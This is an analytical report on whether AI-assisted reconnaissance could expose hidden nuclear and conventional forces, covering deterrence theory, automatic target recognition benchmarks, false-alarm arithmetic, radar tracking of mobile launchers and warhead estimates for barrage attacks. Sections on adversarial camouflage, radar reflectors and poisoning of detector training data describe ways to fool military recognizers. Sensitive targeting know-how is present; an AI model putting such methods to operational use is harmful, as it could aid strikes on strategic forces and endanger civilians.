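# Could AI-enabled reconnaissance make nuclear and conventional forces targetable and undermine deterrence?

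## Why deterrence depends on forces that are hard to find

Deterrence means discouraging an attack by convincing a potential attacker that it would lose more than it gained. Between states with nuclear weapons, it rests mainly on the threat that enough of the victim's weapons would survive an attack to devastate the attacker in return. A first strike is an attack meant to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can use them, and a second-strike force consists of the weapons that could survive a first strike and retaliate. Strategists call any attack on an enemy's weapons, rather than its cities, counterforce. A first strike is the most ambitious form of counterforce.

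Many second-strike weapons survive because an enemy cannot find them in time. Artificial intelligence (AI) might change that, since satellites, aircraft and undersea microphones gather more data than human analysts can review, and AI is good at finding faint patterns in large amounts of data. In a March 2026 interview with the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said that while deterrence holds, even a state with a long lead in AI has to restrain itself for fear of reprisal. If AI undid deterrence, they said, that state could threaten and coerce nuclear-armed rivals in ways no state can today.

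The political scientist Daryl Press, in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* (2023), traces the strength of nuclear deterrence to physical facts about the weapons. They are small, so an owner can hide them. Each is so destructive that an attacker has to find and destroy nearly all of them. Missile defenses are also unreliable, so many of the surviving weapons would reach their targets. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that an American nuclear-powered missile submarine carries up to 20 long-range missiles with four or five warheads each, so an attacker that missed one submarine could face 80 to 100 warheads in reply.

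Experts have never agreed on how likely retaliation must be to deter an attack. The optimists, as Press calls them, think that even a small chance of terrible retaliation will stop most rational leaders. Pessimists answer that deterrence must also work against an enraged or desperate enemy, and that this requires assured retaliation. Nearly all governments have sided with the pessimists about their own forces. China was long the exception, but Press thinks its leaders have now given up that position. The disagreement matters for AI because a search that exposed nine-tenths of an arsenal might leave an optimist fairly calm, while a pessimist would have started worrying well before that.

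### How the weapons survive

Silos, the reinforced underground shafts that hold many long-range missiles, rely on hardness rather than secrecy to survive. Construction on that scale is visible from orbit, and *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) follows the building of three new Chinese silo fields using commercial satellite images and other open sources. A silo can withstand a nuclear explosion unless the warhead lands close by, so the attacker's accuracy matters more than the size of the bomb. According to Press, a warhead's destructive radius grows only with the cube root of its explosive yield, so halving the miss distance lets a warhead with one-eighth of the yield threaten the silo just as much. The silo's owner can also launch on warning, which means firing in retaliation after sensors detect an attack but before it lands.

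Mobile launchers are vehicles, usually heavy trucks, that carry, raise and fire a missile. They have far less armor than a silo, so they survive by moving and hiding. Lalwani explains that crews park them under netting, under bridges or in tunnels, and drive between hiding places in short bursts, preferably at night or beneath thick cloud.

Submarines are hard to find because the search area covers tens of millions of square miles and seawater blocks radar almost completely. Hunters have to rely mostly on sound, and engineers have spent decades making the boats quiet. Submarines are so hard to hear that, according to Winter-Levy, they sometimes collide with one another underwater.

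Bombers are an exception because they are normally easy to find. They sit on a handful of airfields that every rival has photographed, and they survive only by dispersing to other airfields or taking off before the attack arrives. Press sees some value in dispersal because it is visible, so a government can use it to signal alarm, though the same signal may make a crisis worse.

Most nuclear states mix these methods, partly in case a breakthrough defeats one of them. The mixture also makes an attack harder to time, because hunting down mobile launchers may take a while and would warn the rest of the force. The table shows what each state relied on in January 2026, based on Kristensen and Korda's estimates. The split between Russia's silo-based and truck-mounted missiles comes from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear forces, 2026*. The table excludes American and Russian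 short-range weapons.

| State | Land-based missile launchers | Submarines | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 400, all in silos | 14 | 65 bombers |
| Russia | 126 in silos, 198 mobile | 13 | 60 bombers |
| China | About 340 silos, not all loaded; 132 mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles; 300 for the shorter-range DF-26, a third with a nuclear role | 6 | 20 bombers |
| France | None | 4 | 50 fighters |
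| United Kingdom | None | 4 | None |
| India | 88 | 4, of which perhaps 3 operational | 48 fighters |
| Pakistan | 126 | None with nuclear weapons yet | 36 fighters |
| Israel | 50 | 5 diesel-electric boats that may carry nuclear cruise missiles | About 50 fighters |
| North Korea | More than 150 short- and medium-range; long-range number uncertain | None operational | None listed |

What an attacker would have to find therefore differs by country. Britain keeps at least one submarine at sea at all times, with about 40 warheads aboard. A surprise attack might catch the other boats in port, leaving only that one to find. The United States has no road-mobile missiles (Winter-Levy says voters would not accept nuclear weapons on the highway), so the weapons it hides are all at sea. In Russia, mobile launchers carry roughly half of the warheads assigned to intercontinental land-based missiles.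 Kristensen and colleagues think that nearly all Chinese warheads are stored away from their missiles. A hidden launcher is useless without its warhead, so China's hiding problem also includes the depots and the roads out of them.

### What it takes to hit a hidden weapon

A weapon is targetable when an enemy can locate, identify and follow it precisely enough, and for long enough, to hit it before it moves or fires. This takes five successive steps, and the attack fails if any step fails.

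To find a mobile missile launcher, an attacker needs a sensor covering the right place at the right moment. A satellite in low orbit passes over quickly, and specialists call the gap before the next look the revisit time. Analysts or software must then distinguish the launcher from ordinary trucks and deliberate decoys. A launcher they miss survives, while a false alarm (a detection where there is no target) takes up attention and may waste a warhead. Even if they identify a launcher correctly, they may not know the most important fact, which is whether its missile is nuclear or conventional. The DF-26 launcher can carry either, and an image of the truck may not show which.

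The attacker must then track the launcher. Once it drives out of view, the attacker knows only the area where it may now be, called the area of uncertainty. On open ground, that area grows with the square of the elapsed time, so doubling the delay quadruples the area to search. The attacker must also strike in time. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China, and the launcher may leave or fire during the flight. An attacker who doesn't know the launcher's exact location can bombard the whole area with nuclear warheads, and most unclassified models assume this approach, according to Winter-Levy. But warheads are limited, so he sees AI's main contribution as shrinking the area that an attacker would have to search and hit. Finally, the attacker has to confirm the kill or else guess whether to use another weapon on what may be a burnt-out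 decoy.

Improving one step can raise the success rate of the whole chain by fewer percentage points, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that each of the five steps works nine times in ten, independently of the others. The whole chain then works about 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). If AI raises recognition alone from 90 to 99 percent, the total rises only to 65 percent. If following the target works one time in ten, the total cannot exceed 10 percent, however good the other steps are. Real steps are not independent, and a patient attacker can look again after losing a target, so the arithmetic is only a rough guide. Still, a claim that AI can spot missile launchers in satellite images covers only one of the five steps.

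The links also differ in how far an attacker can practice them. Press describes how American forces followed Soviet submarines in peacetime, learning their routes and habits, and thinks that similar operations probably continue today. An attacker can therefore get better at looking, recognizing and following by practicing on the real target. But nobody can rehearse a simultaneous strike on every weapon a rival owns, so a leader who ordered one would be relying on a plan whose final steps had never been tried at full scale.

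A state could also blunt retaliation without finding the weapons, by disabling the command networks that carry the order to fire or by shooting down missiles in flight. Cutting communications may not prevent retaliation. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister to use if they judge that the country has been lost, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation after its leadership's death. Disabling command networks and shooting down missiles would both be far easier ways to limit retaliation if the attacker had already found and destroyed most of the arsenal, because fewer weapons would remain to be stopped.

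### Whether hiding is getting harder

*The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) makes the best-known case that nuclear forces are becoming easier to find and destroy. It argues that the computer revolution is eroding the two main ways to protect nuclear weapons, hardening and concealment. Warheads now land close enough to destroy silos reliably, while concealment is harder because sensors are more varied, watch for longer at a stretch and transmit data faster. Arsenals have also shrunk since the Cold War, leaving fewer targets to destroy. In a policy brief on the article, the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, Lieber and Press accept that states can still deploy arsenals that survive, but expect this to be hardest for weaker countries with few weapons. The brief counts AI among the advances that add to the effect of better accuracy and sensing, and by 2023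 Press was describing how AI helps analysts pick out concealed and moving targets in raw intelligence data.

Their opponents reply that hiders adapt. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect every advance in detection to provoke a countermeasure, and many countermeasures, such as nets over roads, dummy launchers and trucks that drive faster, are cheap. In a war the hider could also attack the seeker's satellites. None of this requires AI as good as the seeker's. The hider only has to leave the attacker unsure of having found everything, because a leader considering a first strike needs extraordinary confidence.

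Both camps think that sensing is improving and that a careful state can keep a survivable force, so they disagree mostly about the pace of change and how much care states will take. Press has the stronger argument on one point, which is that a state must know its forces are exposed before it can adapt. A government can estimate from a rival's missile tests whether its silos are still hard enough, but it may be unable to tell whether an enemy has learned to follow its submarines. Winter-Levy concedes something similar about the Cold War, when the Soviet navy was slow to adapt and American submarine hunters had an advantage for a time, but he doubts that the advantage ever came close to permitting a disarming strike.

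### Why discovery means something else for conventional forces

The threat of nuclear retaliation deters by punishment. Armies, ships and air defenses deter mostly by denial, which means making an attack likely to fail. According to Schaub (2009), a threat of punishment increases what an attacker expects to lose through defiance, while a threat of denial reduces what it expects to gain. Nakao (2019), in *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment*, distinguishes the two by what the defender hits, which is the aggressor's military forces in denial and civilian life in punishment.

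An attacker gains little from destroying part of a nuclear arsenal unless it can destroy nearly all of it, but every conventional launcher it destroys makes the next stage of a campaign easier. If a country has 100 mobile nuclear launchers with one warhead each, and an enemy can find and destroy 90 of them, the prospect of losing ten cities to the remaining warheads would still restrain almost any government. If a country guards its coast with 100 launchers for conventional anti-ship missiles and loses 90, the invasion fleet will probably get ashore.

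Conventional forces are also harder to hide. A nuclear missile deters without being used, so its crew can concentrate on concealing it. Troops trying to stop an invasion have to move, use radar and radios, and fire their weapons over weeks or months, and sensors can detect each of these activities. If the enemy fails to find them one day, it can try again the next, using what it learned.

Reconnaissance also helps defenders. An invader has to gather ships and vehicles and move them forward, usually in the open, and a defender who can see and hit them is more likely to defeat the attack. Sensors that expose an invasion fleet may therefore strengthen deterrence by denial, even though the same sensors can weaken deterrence by punishment when they expose a missile submarine.

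## How AI picks out military targets in sensor data

Engineers use the term automatic target recognition for tasks such as spotting a launcher in an image and telling it apart from other vehicles. *Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (2020), which describes a Lockheed Martin system, traces the field back to the detection of bombers in radar data during the Second World War. Current systems mostly use neural networks, programs that adjust millions of internal numbers until their outputs match a set of labeled examples. The Lockheed system searches large areas for objects of interest and monitors "watch boxes" drawn around important sites.

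### What each sensor records and misses

Optical satellites and aircraft record reflected sunlight, and their pictures are the easiest to interpret. At half a meter per pixel, a 20-meter launcher spans 40 pixels, enough to show its outline. Darkness, cloud, a tunnel roof or a well-made camouflage net will hide it. Infrared sensors record heat, so they work at night and may pick up a warm engine. But cloud blocks them too, and a truck whose engine has been off for a few hours may be about as warm as the ground around it.

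Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image from a moving satellite or aircraft, at night and through cloud. The radar sends out microwave pulses from one position and receives the echoes at later positions along its path (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025, *SAIPAS*). A computer then combines the echoes into a much sharper picture than the same antenna could produce standing still. People find the picture's bright reflections and dark shadows hard to read, which is a good reason to have software interpret them. Vehicles can still be hidden from most imaging radars in dense forest and from all of them in tunnels.

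Signals sensors pick up radio and radar transmissions. They can cover a very wide area and reveal a unit parked under a roof, but they can't detect a crew that stays silent, and the positions they give are often too imprecise for targeting. Press also lists seismic, acoustic and radiological sensors placed on the ground near important sites, which can identify a vehicle and in some cases its cargo. That could help with the DF-26, which can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead, but someone would first have to plant the sensor beside the right road.

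### How a model searches an image

In *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites*, Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020) searched about 90,000 square kilometers of southeast China for air-defense missile sites. They trained a network on satellite images of 101 such sites elsewhere in China and 404 images of nearby places that had none. They then cut their images of the search area into 19.7 million overlapping squares, and the network scored each square on how closely it resembled a missile site. The team discarded every score below 0.9 and merged neighboring hits, which left 354 candidate locations. These included all 16 sites known to be in the area and 338 places that were not missile sites.

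A second round removed most of the false candidates. The team used other networks to search sharper images of each candidate for launch pads, missiles, launch vehicles and groups of launch vehicles. A small final network then assessed each candidate by how many of each were found. The best version that kept all 16 real missile sites cut the false candidates from 338 to 39. Another version cut them to 11 but missed one real site. The team tried more than 200 combinations on the same 16 sites, so the best scores probably overstate the method's accuracy a little.

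Every user of such software faces the choice between those two versions. A lower threshold for raising an alert flags more real targets but also more barns, fuel trucks and construction sites. No setting avoids this tradeoff, although better training data or a better network can make it less severe.

### Why most alerts can be false

The detection rate is the share of the real targets in the images that the software flags. The false alarm rate is the share of empty tiles that it flags by mistake. What an attacker most wants to know is the share of alerts that are real, and this depends on both rates and on how rare the target is:

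share of alerts that are real = (targets × detection rate) ÷ (targets × detection rate + empty tiles × false alarm rate)

Suppose a country hides its launchers in a deployment area of 1,000,000 square kilometers, roughly the size of Egypt. The area divides into 100 million tiles, each 100 meters across. During the search, 100 launchers are in the open where the sensors can record them, and the software detects 90 percent of them. The table shows the results of one sweep at three false alarm rates.

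| False alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 tiles | 90 | About 100 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 tiles | 90 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100 tiles | 90 | About 1,000,000 | 0.009% |

Software in the last row classifies 99 percent of tiles correctly but is useless on its own. Cannaday and colleagues similarly calculate that a detector with 99 percent average accuracy would make about 88,000 errors in an area of only 10,000 square kilometers.

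The search also suggests which row is realistic. If the search area is divided into 100-meter tiles, the first round produced more than 30 false candidates per million tiles, the second about four, and the strictest version about one. The top row is therefore within reach for a fixed site with pads, vehicles and missiles together, but a single truck under a tree has much less to recognize.

Human review could make ten thousand false alerts more manageable. In an earlier version of the Chinese search, reviewing about 2,100 candidates took 42 minutes on average, 81 times faster than a search by eye. At that pace, one analyst could review 10,000 alerts in a little over three hours, and 20 analysts could do it in ten minutes. But a half-hidden truck would take longer to judge than a whole missile base, and analysts would have to start again with every new sweep because the launchers move.

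If the defender puts out 1,000 decoy launchers that trigger the software as often as real ones do, they add 900 false alerts. In the top row, the share of alerts that come from real launchers then falls from 47 percent to about 8 percent.

### Directing and combining sensors

An attacker can reduce false alerts by using one sensor's alert to direct another, a technique called cueing. A signals satellite might pick up a burst of radio traffic and locate it to within a few kilometers. A radar satellite then images that area, and if software flags a large vehicle there, a drone or an optical satellite takes a closer look. The expensive sensor with a narrow view only has to examine places where a cheaper, wider one has already detected something. In the Chinese search, the team similarly used the sharper of its two sets of satellite images only around candidates from the first round.

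Bracken (2020), in *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, expects the breakthrough to come from combining many sources of data. During the Cold War, satellites passed over only occasionally, and reports from agents were rare. Now an attacker can "touch" a target repeatedly with drone video, satellites, phone tracking, hacked computers and security cameras. Bracken argues that none of these technologies will be enough alone, and that only AI can aim such a complicated collection of sensors and extract targets from their data.

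Several weak clues can add up to a strong one. Before the search, the odds that a given tile holds an exposed launcher are one to a million. Each clue multiplies those odds by how many times more often it appears when a launcher is there than when none is. In the table's middle row, an alert appears for 90 percent of launchers and 0.01 percent of empty tiles, so it multiplies the odds by 9,000, to about 1 to 100. If a second sensor checks every flagged tile, detecting 90 percent of the launchers and wrongly confirming 1 percent of the false alerts, it multiplies the odds by another 90, which makes them close to even. A third sensor with the same performance raises them to about 73 to 1.

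The attacker's list now has about 73 real launchers and only one mistake, but 27 of the original 100 launchers are missing because each check discarded some real ones. That may be an excellent result for an air force trying to destroy as many launchers as it can this week, but it is poor for a first strike, which has to find nearly all of them. Software that combines all three scores, so that a strong clue can make up for a weak one, would miss fewer launchers than a rule that requires each target to pass every check.

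The multiplication also assumes that the sensors err independently, which is often false. A good dummy launcher with a metal frame and a heater could mislead optical, radar and infrared sensors at once, and a tunnel hides a real launcher from all three. In those cases the second and third sensors add much less than they would if their errors were independent.

AI helps at every point in this process. It can search millions of image tiles in the time an analyst takes to search a few hundred, and it can watch many places at once. It can also pick up patterns too faint or spread out for a person to notice, such as a slight change in supply traffic before a unit leaves its base. But it can't find something that no sensor recorded. If another 200 launchers are sitting in tunnels during the sweep, even perfect recognition would miss all of them. A model could only guess from past movements which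 tunnels are occupied, though that might help point the sensors.

### How recognizers have scored

Most published tests measure recognition under easier conditions than those in a war. The main radar test uses MSTAR, a set of images that American defense research agencies released in the 1990s. It covers ten military vehicles, and nearly all of the public images come from a single grassy site. In the standard test, researchers train a network on images taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees, then test it on images taken at 15 degrees. Networks now get about 99 percent right.

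Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATRNet-STAR*, built a harder test at China's National University of Defense Technology. They used a drone-mounted radar to image 40 types of civilian vehicle in a city, a factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil. When training and test images came from the same mix of places, the best network identified the vehicle type correctly 96.4 percent of the time. The team then trained ten recognizers only on images from the sandstone and bare soil, and tested them on images from the city, factory and woodland. The best of them scored 33.6 percent. The network that had done best in the first test fell to 19.5 percent overall and to 2.7 percent in woodland.

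Trees and buildings cause much of this. They cast radar shadows over part of a vehicle and add their own echoes, some of which overlap the vehicle in the image. The viewing angle also matters a lot. After training only at 15 degrees, the best network scored 21.3 percent at 60 degrees. Changing the radar frequency lowered scores much less, and the best network still scored 89.2 percent.

Telling a very large missile launcher from ordinary traffic is easier than telling 40 cars, vans and trucks apart, so in that respect these numbers understate how well AI could find launchers. But they overstate it in another respect, because the drone flew only a few hundred meters up and recorded details of 12 to 15 centimeters. Liu and colleagues note that the large public collections of satellite radar images are coarser than a meter, which makes vehicles in cluttered places hard to recognize.

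Another explanation for the falling scores is that the networks were partly recognizing the ground. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) tested this by blacking out the vehicle in every MSTAR image and training a modern network on what was left. The network still got 73.3 percent right, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Researchers had known about this problem since the mid-2000s. Shaya found the same flaw in the newer Chinese images, with 63.3 percent right after the vehicle was removed. The background helps only on familiar ground. On new terrain, the network scored 22.8 percent with the full image and 30.8 percent with only the vehicle, so the surroundings were misleading it. A network that other researchers had pretrained on about 180,000 radar images relied on the background even more.

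This is a problem for recognizers trained on peacetime images, because most images of a mobile launcher will show it at its base, on a training ground or on a road that crews use regularly. If the network has learned to recognize the garage and the concrete as much as the truck, its score will drop when the truck drives into a forest. Cannaday and colleagues saw a hint of this when they retrained their missile detector so that an empty launch pad no longer counted as evidence of a missile. Adding the retrained detector to the site search made the ranking of candidates worse than using no missile detector. Their detector for launch vehicles held up much better, so the problem does not affect every detector equally.

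Shaya also tested what happens when a recognizer's training data shows most vehicles from a given angle but lacks a few. When the nearest training angle was 45 degrees away, the recognizer identified the missing vehicles correctly only 9 percent of the time, compared with 22.4 percent when no vehicle had examples from that angle. In nearly nine cases out of ten, it mislabeled the missing vehicle as one it had been trained on from that angle, and an analyst would receive the wrong answer without any warning. Shaya suggests using the known angle of every image as a simple safeguard, with the software passing a case to a person whenever its nearest training example comes from a very different angle.

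Results from ordinary cameras are equally mixed. *Deep Learning for Recognizing Mobile Targets in Satellite Imagery* (2020), another Lockheed Martin paper, reported accuracy of 95 percent or higher, though some small vehicles, including excavators and road graders, were harder to recognize. More recent European tests used more difficult images. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of publicly available detectors, none trained on military data, on 3,316 video frames of soldiers, tanks, armored vehicles and civilian cars in France and Norway. The best detector scored 29.3 percent in average precision, a measure that accounts for both missed objects and false alarms and would be 100 percent for a perfect detector.

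Extra training on civilian drone footage raised the detectors' scores on the aerial images, in one case from 17.5 to 27.1 percent. The detectors still did worst on small objects seen from the air, where all of them scored under 10 percent by a stricter measure. Some errors that could lower a score hardly matter in practice, such as leaving a tank's gun barrel outside the box drawn around it. Even so, Liezenga and colleagues conclude that a military recognizer needs military training data.

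*Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) tested a general image-and-text model, with no special training for the task, on 289 vehicles cropped from three public videos of the war in Ukraine. The researchers had already located the vehicles, so the model only had to classify them. It correctly identified 81 percent in the first video, 45 percent in the second and 88 percent in the third, and the researchers attribute the differences to video quality. They list bad weather, smoke, camouflage and objects that block the view as common reasons why such models do worse in the field.

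These tests probably understate what a major power can do. The networks are fairly small, and their training data came mostly from civilian or public sources. An intelligence agency may have years of classified pictures of the launchers it wants to find. It is hard for outsiders to establish how well its software performs. Bracken calls the plans for hunting mobile missiles highly secret in every country that has them, and *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) relies on technical, media and industry reports where official sources are lacking.

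Even a secret archive lacks pictures of a whole mobile missile force whose crews expect an attack because, according to Bracken, no country has ever fully dispersed its mobile missiles from their peacetime locations. Those crews might use roads they have never driven in an exercise, park among civilian trucks, or leave their usual escort vehicles behind. An agency can stage such scenes with its own trucks or generate them by computer, but it would have to guess what the other side will do.

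### Deliberate attempts to mislead the software

A military hiding its forces can also try to fool the recognition software. Researchers have known for more than a decade that small, carefully computed changes to an image can make a neural network give the wrong answer. The hiding side can rarely edit a satellite's images, so it would usually have to change the vehicle or the ground around it, which may not work as well.

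The usual tool for deceiving radar is a corner reflector, an arrangement of metal plates that sends back a strong echo. Lemeire and colleagues simulated four of them on and around a target and used a computer search to find the positions that would mislead the recognizer most. One well-known recognizer then gave the wrong answer 69.1 percent of the time, even though the attacker did not know the radar's viewing direction. However, the attacker knew the recognizer's inner workings, which a real missile crew would not. Nobody has yet published a demonstration of such an attack against a real radar in flight.

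Tests with printed patterns on real vehicles have had mixed results. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, designed decals for vehicle roofs using only colors their printer could reproduce. In simulation, the best decal made one model fail about 12 percentage points more often than an ordinary decal of the same size did. The effect on object detectors was under 3 points. When the team printed decals and photographed them from above, they found no effect, but the test was too small to rule out one as large as in the simulation. Among the earlier physical tests they review, one reported success, while another found such attacks much harder from overhead than previous work had suggested.

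Distance is part of the difficulty. The decals in the simulation were two meters wide, and each image pixel covered less than six centimeters. In a satellite image at half a meter per pixel, the same decal would be four pixels wide, and any fine pattern would blur into a flat color.

Covering the whole vehicle may work better. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026), from Carnegie Mellon University, used an image generator to design camouflage that also looks natural to people. The camouflage misled detectors that had not been used to design it, and early physical trials were promising. *VFACamou* (2026) did the same for clothing and lowered detection rates for people in drone images across eight detectors. Both results are for fairly close range, where the pattern is visible.

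An enemy could also tamper with a recognizer by slipping doctored pictures into its training data. *AutoDetect* (2025) studied this threat for military object detectors. Few large military image sets are public, so the researchers had to assemble their own set of only 1,456 images from online sources. Developers who collect training pictures the same way are exposed to this kind of tampering, since anyone can post pictures online.

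Press mentions the skeptics' warning that early algorithms were easy to spoof, but expects the advantage to shift toward the searcher because the software keeps improving and will have more data to learn from each year. He may be right about the trend. But a missile crew can't test a particular trick against the enemy's classified software, and the enemy can't be sure that its software has been exposed to every trick. Both sides could go into a war not knowing whether the camouflage works.

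## Following and striking mobile missile launchers

Suppose the software is right, and the truck under the trees is a missile launcher. If the crew has driven off since the satellite passed over, the launcher's area of uncertainty on open ground is a circle:

area of uncertainty = π(vt)²

A launcher may be anywhere in a circle of area π(vt)², where v is its speed and t is the time since it was last seen. At 40 km/h, it may be up to 6.7 km away after 10 minutes, so the circle covers about 140 square kilometers. After 30 minutes, the circle covers about 1,260 square kilometers, roughly the size of the city of Los Angeles. If one nuclear warhead destroys any launcher within 3 km, bombarding the whole circle takes at least 5 warheads after 10 minutes and at least 45 after 30. The real numbers would be higher because the areas destroyed by each warhead must overlap to leave no gaps.

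Roads help the attacker. A launcher confined to a single road can only move forward or back, so the stretch to bombard grows in proportion to the elapsed time. The table compares the two cases, again assuming a speed of 40 km/h and a 3 km radius.

| Time since last seen | Area on open ground | Minimum warheads, open ground | Minimum warheads, single road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 35 sq km | 2 | 2 |
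| 10 minutes | 140 sq km | 5 | 3 |
| 30 minutes | 1,260 sq km | 45 | 7 |
| 60 minutes | 5,030 sq km | 178 | 14 |

Most deployment areas fall between these extremes, since a launcher weighing 50 tons or more can't cross rivers, swamps or steep hills except by road. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, estimate that an attacker would need several to a dozen warheads for each launcher on a single road, and at least several dozen if the crew can choose among roads or leave them.

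*Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li 2007) estimates how many warheads the United States would need to destroy a launcher for the DF-31, a Chinese truck-mounted intercontinental missile. Li assumed that the United States knew the launcher's position when it fired from a submarine 4,000 km away, that the warheads took 14 minutes to arrive, and that each destroyed any launcher within about 2.9 km. At 40 km/h, and with China's density of standard roads at the time (0.17 km per square kilometer), the launcher could be anywhere on about 46 km of road, which would take 8 warheads to cover. Where roads are very dense, the attacker would have to cover the whole circle the launcher could have reached, which would take 16. The attacker would need 2 to 4 warheads if the launcher moved at 20 km/h, and 40 to 80 if it moved at 90 km/h, a speed Li thought technically challenging for such vehicles.

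Li assumed that China had 20 of these launchers and concluded that driving around would not save them once the United States had located them all. Even at 80 warheads per launcher, the attack would use 1,600, and American submarines carried 1,632 of the relevant type. That conclusion is weaker now because China has about 132 mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles. If they moved at 40 km/h, the same attack would take about 1,050 to 2,100 warheads. At the usual loading of four or five warheads per missile, all 14 American missile submarines together would carry about 1,100 to 1,400. The missiles can carry more, but the attacker would also need warheads for China's silos. Bombarding circles this large is therefore far less attractive against China than it was in 2007, and an attacker would want much more recent information about each launcher's location.

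Frequent looks shrink the circle in which the launcher could be when the attacker fires, but the launcher can keep moving for the missile's whole flight. Even with perfect tracking before launch, a longer flight means a larger circle, unless the weapon can receive a new position on the way. According to Fetter and Sankaran, the United States has not given its nuclear missiles this ability because an enemy might interfere with the signal or even divert the warhead. Its ballistic warheads also can't maneuver after the missile releases them, about 10 minutes after launch. Steering is the easier problem. American engineers developed maneuvering warheads in the 1970s, and such warheads can shift course by hundreds of kilometers in the last minute of flight, much farther than the launcher could have driven since the missile was fired.

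All these numbers apply only if the launcher is moving. If it is parked and its crew gets no warning, one or two accurate warheads may be enough to destroy it. Li assumed that crews would keep driving throughout a dangerous crisis because China had no effective system for detecting incoming missiles.

### Why a track breaks

Optical satellites can't follow a launcher for long. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that darkness and cloud allow them to see land only about 30 percent of the time. The American company Planet plans to photograph a given place up to 30 times a day. If the images were evenly spaced, a launcher driving at 40 km/h could still be anywhere within an area of 3,200 square kilometers by the time the next one was taken. Following launchers at night and in bad weather requires radar.

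Radar satellites have two relevant modes. The first, synthetic aperture radar, produces images of stationary objects, either in wide strips with coarse detail or in a narrow "spotlight" with fine detail. The second, moving target indication, detects echoes whose frequency has shifted slightly because the object is moving toward or away from the satellite. Software suppresses all other echoes, leaving a map of moving dots that shows where vehicles are going but usually not what they are.

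Detecting that shift from orbit is difficult. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which does cost and technical studies for the US Congress, examined four possible radar constellations in *Alternatives for Military Space Radar* (2007). From a satellite, the ground appears to move at about 15,000 miles per hour, and the software has to pick out a truck moving only a few miles per hour faster. With a 40-square-meter antenna, the processing would have to work near its theoretical limit to detect anything slower than about 20 miles per hour. AI may bring the processing closer to that limit but can't change it. A bigger antenna would help but would cost more.

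A satellite in a higher orbit would keep each launcher in view for longer, but its radar would need 100 times the power or antenna area at 10,000 km that it needs at 1,000 km. Designers therefore prefer low orbits, where each satellite soon passes out of view and another must take over. In CBO's designs, the batteries could run the radar at full power for only 30 minutes of each 105-minute orbit.

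A launcher that stops disappears from the map of moving dots. The radar can switch to imaging and look for a parked truck at the last position, but a dot may also vanish while the launcher is still moving. A launcher driving across the radar's line of sight moves neither toward nor away from the satellite, so it produces almost no frequency shift to detect. Li calculated that a launcher driving in a straight line at 20 km/h could stay invisible for 36 to 100 seconds and travel 200 to 560 meters. A launcher also crosses the line of sight during almost every turn. If it turns at a busy intersection, several dots may emerge, and the radar can't distinguish the launcher from the other vehicles.

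Under Discoverer II, an American program that Congress ended in 2000, software would have continued a launcher's track along every road leading out of an intersection. This avoids losing the launcher immediately, but the number of possible tracks grows with each intersection. AI could discard some of them by comparing speeds, stops and earlier routes, which is probably one of its more useful contributions to tracking. This filtering would work better on an empty mountain road than in a suburb full of trucks.

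Buildings and trees create longer gaps. Li considered a launcher driving 3 meters from a row of three-story buildings. The buildings hide it until the satellite is more than 51 degrees above the horizon, and above 70 degrees strong echoes from the ground prevent the radar's moving-target mode from working. The radar therefore has less than a one-in-four chance of detecting the launcher. It has almost no chance on a road lined with spreading trees.

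Li also calculated how many satellites the United States would need if China put a box with flat, slightly tilted sides over the launcher to deflect radar waves. The proposed American system of 21 satellites could detect a target with a radar cross-section (a measure of how strongly it reflects radar) of 10 square meters. If the box cut the cross-section to 2 square meters, the United States would need 50 satellites. It would need 200 at 0.2 square meters and 2,139 at the theoretical minimum of 0.01. No real truck is likely to reach that minimum, partly because the driver has to see out of the front, but the box would be worth building even without reaching it.

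Li concluded that the proposed system could not follow Chinese launchers continuously if their crews took simple precautions, some of which depend on knowing where the satellites are. But Li also assumed, in the radar's favor, that it could detect movement as slow as 2.4 km/h, far below the speed at which CBO expected detection to become difficult.

### Tracking a whole force

Lieber and Press are more optimistic about the search, and North Korea is their main example. They mapped the country's roads, analyzed how much of them radar and other remote sensors could cover, and concluded that its mobile missiles were vulnerable to detection and destruction. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, calls the analysis impressive but notes a caveat in one of their footnotes, that the results can't be applied directly to much bigger countries such as Russia and China. China has about 80 times North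 Korea's area and Russia about 140 times. An attacker could also fly radar aircraft just outside North Korea's borders, but most of the interior of Russia or China would be out of range of such flights.

Continuously tracking a truck is also harder than imaging the road it is on. CBO found that five satellites could produce an image of a given place with 1-meter detail about 45 minutes after an order, on average, and 21 satellites could do it in under 7. A launcher driving at 40 km/h could be anywhere within an area of about 2,800 square kilometers after 45 minutes, compared with less than 70 in the shorter time. But CBO expected substantial gaps in moving-target coverage for every constellation it studied, and judged them all impractical for tracking individual vehicles without other sensors. It estimated that the constellations would cost from about $25 billion to more than $90 billion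 over 20 years, in 2007 dollars.

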